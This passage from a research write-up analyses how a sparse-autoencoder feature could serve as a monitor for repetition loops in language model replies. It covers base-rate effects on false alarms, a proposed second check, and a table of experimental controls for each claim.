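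| Loops in 100,000 replies | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 2,500 | 2,375 | 4,875 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The first row is like a research test set with equal numbers of looping and ordinary replies. The second matches Qwen3-8B's looping rate of 2.5% on a sample of SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not loop on that sample, so the last row may be closer to everyday use of such models.

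For half of the alarms to be true when 1% of replies loop, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal replies. This is hard for a monitor that checks every sentence, because even one false alarm per 1,000 sentences would flag about 5% of normal 50-sentence replies.

A second check, based on the text, would help. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, 78% of the remaining alarms would be true. But this assumes that the text behind the false alarms would pass the second check as normal. Requested repetition is likely to trigger both the feature and a count of repeated words, so the second check should be done by a person or a language model that has read the request.

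### Which controls each claim needs

Claim (d), that the conversation has gone wrong, depends on the conversation's purpose, so testing it requires one more control. People have to judge whether each conversation has gone wrong without seeing the feature values.

In the table, "needed" means that a simpler explanation of a positive result would remain without the control.

| Control | (a) The text so far repeats | (b) The model is about to repeat | (c) The feature helps to produce repetition | (d) The conversation has gone wrong |
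|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop quoted in a user's message | Helps | Needed | – | Needed |
| Requested repetition | Helps | Helps | – | Needed |
| Incoherent text without repetition | Needed | Helps | – | Helps |
| Shuffled words | Needed | Helps | – | – |
| Another model reads the transcript | – | Helps | – | Helps |
| Matched tokens and positions | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Random features or random models | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
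| Second SAE training run | Helps | Helps | Needed | Helps |
| Threshold from separate data | Needed | Needed | – | Needed |
| Many continuations from one prefix | – | Strongest test | Strongest test, if researchers also change the feature | – |
| Judgment of purpose without feature values | – | – | – | Needed |
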